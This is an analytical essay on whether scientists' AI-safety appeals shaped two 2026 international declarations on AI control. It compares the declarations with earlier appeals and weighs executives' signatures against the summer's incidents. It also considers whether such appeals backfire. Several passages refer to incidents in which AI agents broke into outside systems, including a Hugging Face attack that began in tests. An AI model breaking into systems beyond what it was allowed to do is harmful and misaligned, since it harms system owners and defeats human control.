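The two main declarations of late 2026, the Call for Control in September and the Paris declaration in November, contain several ideas from the International Dialogues on AI Safety and the Red Lines Call, but almost all of these ideas could have come from other sources.

| Idea in the declarations | Earlier appeal | Other possible source |
|---|---|---|
| States meet when AI crosses capability thresholds (September) | Venice dialogue, 2024 | AI companies' own safety frameworks |
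| Verification by an international institution (September) | Venice dialogue; Red Lines Call, 2025 | Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors |
| Ways to shut models down, even during training (Paris) | Oxford dialogue, 2023; Red Lines Call's website | The July break-ins, which began in tests |
| Reports of serious incidents (both) | Venice dialogue | Ordinary cybersecurity practice; the break-ins |
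| "Loss of control" (Paris) | Venice dialogue; Red Lines Call | Bletchley Declaration; International AI Safety Report |

The closest match is the international institution that leaders proposed in September, since the Venice scientists had suggested most of its functions two years earlier. But no official has said publicly that the drafters used the Venice statement, and a competent diplomat could have compiled the same list of functions from arms-control treaties and company policies.

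Neither declaration contains "red lines" or calls AI safety a "global public good", the campaigns' most distinctive phrases. If the drafters worked from the appeals, they left out the words that would have identified the source. They had a reason to avoid "red lines", since the phrase implies a prohibition and neither declaration prohibits any kind of AI system.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published by the Dutch government, credits as influences the G7's Hiroshima process and its later meeting at Evian, the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, the Security Council session of 23 September and the Call for Control. It does not credit the scientists' dialogues or the Red Lines Call. The Security Council session connects the declaration indirectly to Bengio, whose organisation signed in Paris, but he briefed the Council as an invited expert.

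That version also lists nine governments, up from the six first reported. The additions are Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, so the text gained support from outside the small group that launched it.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, the French organisation that started the Red Lines Call, complained that the Paris declaration was too weak to be effective. The article also notes that the declaration set no shared risk limits, which were the Call's main demand. Coalition-building looks more promising, because AI Safety Connect, which had hosted the Red Lines organisers in 2025, signed the declaration a year later. The campaigners had gained access to the negotiations, or at least to the signing.

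### Break-ins, company chiefs or petitions?

Governments may instead have reacted to the summer's AI break-ins and to warnings from the heads of AI companies. The table compares four public appeals on the conditions that might have mattered.

| Appeal | Did heads of leading AI companies sign? | Had AI agents recently broken into outside systems? | What governments did within six months |
|---|---|---|---|
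| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Yes | No | Held the Bletchley summit |
| Red Lines Call, September 2025 | No | No | None publicly agreed to negotiate |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | No | No | None adopted the ban |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Anthropic's did | Yes | Issued the Call for Control and the Paris declaration |

Governments responded in the two cases where company chiefs had signed. This suggests that the chiefs' signatures may have mattered, which fits the reasons Sunak gave in 2023 and Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave in 2026. But the two 2025 appeals also asked for more. They demanded prohibitions, while the extinction statement asked for attention and the July letter asked for tools. Governments may have responded to the requests that were easier to meet, and four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

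The leaders' Call for Control, as published by the President of the Republic of Finland, cites both reasons, first the break-ins and then the warnings from scientists and executives. Diplomats may list a reason because it is respectable, so the order is weak evidence of which mattered more. Still, no leader could have cited the break-ins a year earlier.

Tests of campaign messages suggest the same. *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), by the American consultancy Engagious, found, to the researchers' surprise, that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophic risk seemed plausible to them. The researchers introduced the Hugging Face break-in for the second round, and it "made a real difference", although participants also began talking about *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. The participants were ordinary Americans rather than ministers, but ministers have to explain themselves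 to the public.

The break-ins do not explain everything, though. Xi Jinping spoke about loss of control in Shanghai on 17 July, four days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and a Chinese standards committee had made addressing the danger a governance principle the previous September. Before the summer's incidents, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reported that 65 per cent of people in the United States thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The incidents also did not produce the same response everywhere. The US government still rejected global rules, even though the break-ins happened on US territory and it heard the same executives.

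The incidents and the executives probably explain why so many leaders acted in September 2026 rather than a year earlier, when many of the same scientists had made similar arguments to little effect. The scientists' longer campaign better explains how leaders understood the incidents. An official who had never heard of loss of control could have treated the break-ins as a cybersecurity problem and asked for better firewalls. The September signatories instead asked for an institution that would respond to growing AI capabilities, a request that the break-ins alone don't explain. The campaign's influence is probable rather than certain, because advances in the technology may have led officials to the same idea without any petition.

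### Could the appeals make things worse?

Some critics think letters like these do harm, in part because a warning about an immensely powerful technology could persuade a government to get it first. Some organisers of unofficial dialogues had seen this happen in conversation. The best-known precedent is a letter that Einstein signed in August 1939, at the urging of the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the American programme, though the first grant was only $6,000 and a British technical report in 1941 did more to speed up the work. In July 1945 Szilard collected 70 signatures from scientists on the bomb project for a petition asking President Truman not to use the weapon on Japan before giving it a chance to surrender on published terms, but the petition never reached Truman.

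The 1939 letter warned a government that a rival might get ahead, while most AI appeals since 2023 have warned of a danger to everyone. Readers can still take such a warning as a reason to compete. Aschenbrenner accepted that superhuman AI was dangerous and argued that America should lead for that reason. But he and the congressional commissioners who asked for a new Manhattan Project also saw China's progress, and would probably have argued for a race without any letter.

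Critics also say that frightening claims advertise AI companies' products. This criticism is more plausible when executives sign a statement while continuing to build AI, as in 2023, than when a statement demands that they stop. But governments seem to notice executives' signatures most, so campaigners who want to avoid advertising AI companies may have to give up their most effective signatories.

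Scientists may also lose trust by campaigning. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested how people reacted to learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump's supporters trusted the journal less and sought less of its information about the pandemic, while Biden's supporters gained little or no trust. The result applies best to appeals that take a party's side. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which should have protected it from much of this effect.

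Petitions can also make it harder for governments to get advice that people accept as neutral. Pielke argues in *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions* that a scientists' petition against President Reagan's missile-defence programme made it impossible to obtain an independent assessment that people would accept as authoritative. The UN's scientific panel on AI faces the same problem, because a government that dislikes the panel's findings can point to the petitions its co-chairs have signed.

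Long lists of names can also distract from the evidence. During the pandemic, scientists published rival open letters about lockdowns. In Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?*, the epidemiologist Deepti Gurdasani said readers should judge such letters by the quality of their evidence, not the number of signatories. Sunetra Gupta, who had helped write one of the letters, answered that hers had made it easier for silent colleagues to speak. The Future of Life Institute had a similar aim for the Statement on Superintelligence.

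There is little sign yet that repeated appeals are losing attention. The Statement on Superintelligence collected about four times as many signatures in six weeks as the 2023 pause letter gathered in total, and far more leaders mentioned AI at the General Assembly in 2026 than four years earlier. A more specific danger is that officials will stop taking the demands literally. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with signatories of the pause letter, found that almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause, and several did not think it was the right step. They signed because they agreed with the letter's general direction. An official who knows this has reason to treat the next demand for a ban as an expression of concern, even if its signatories mean it literally.
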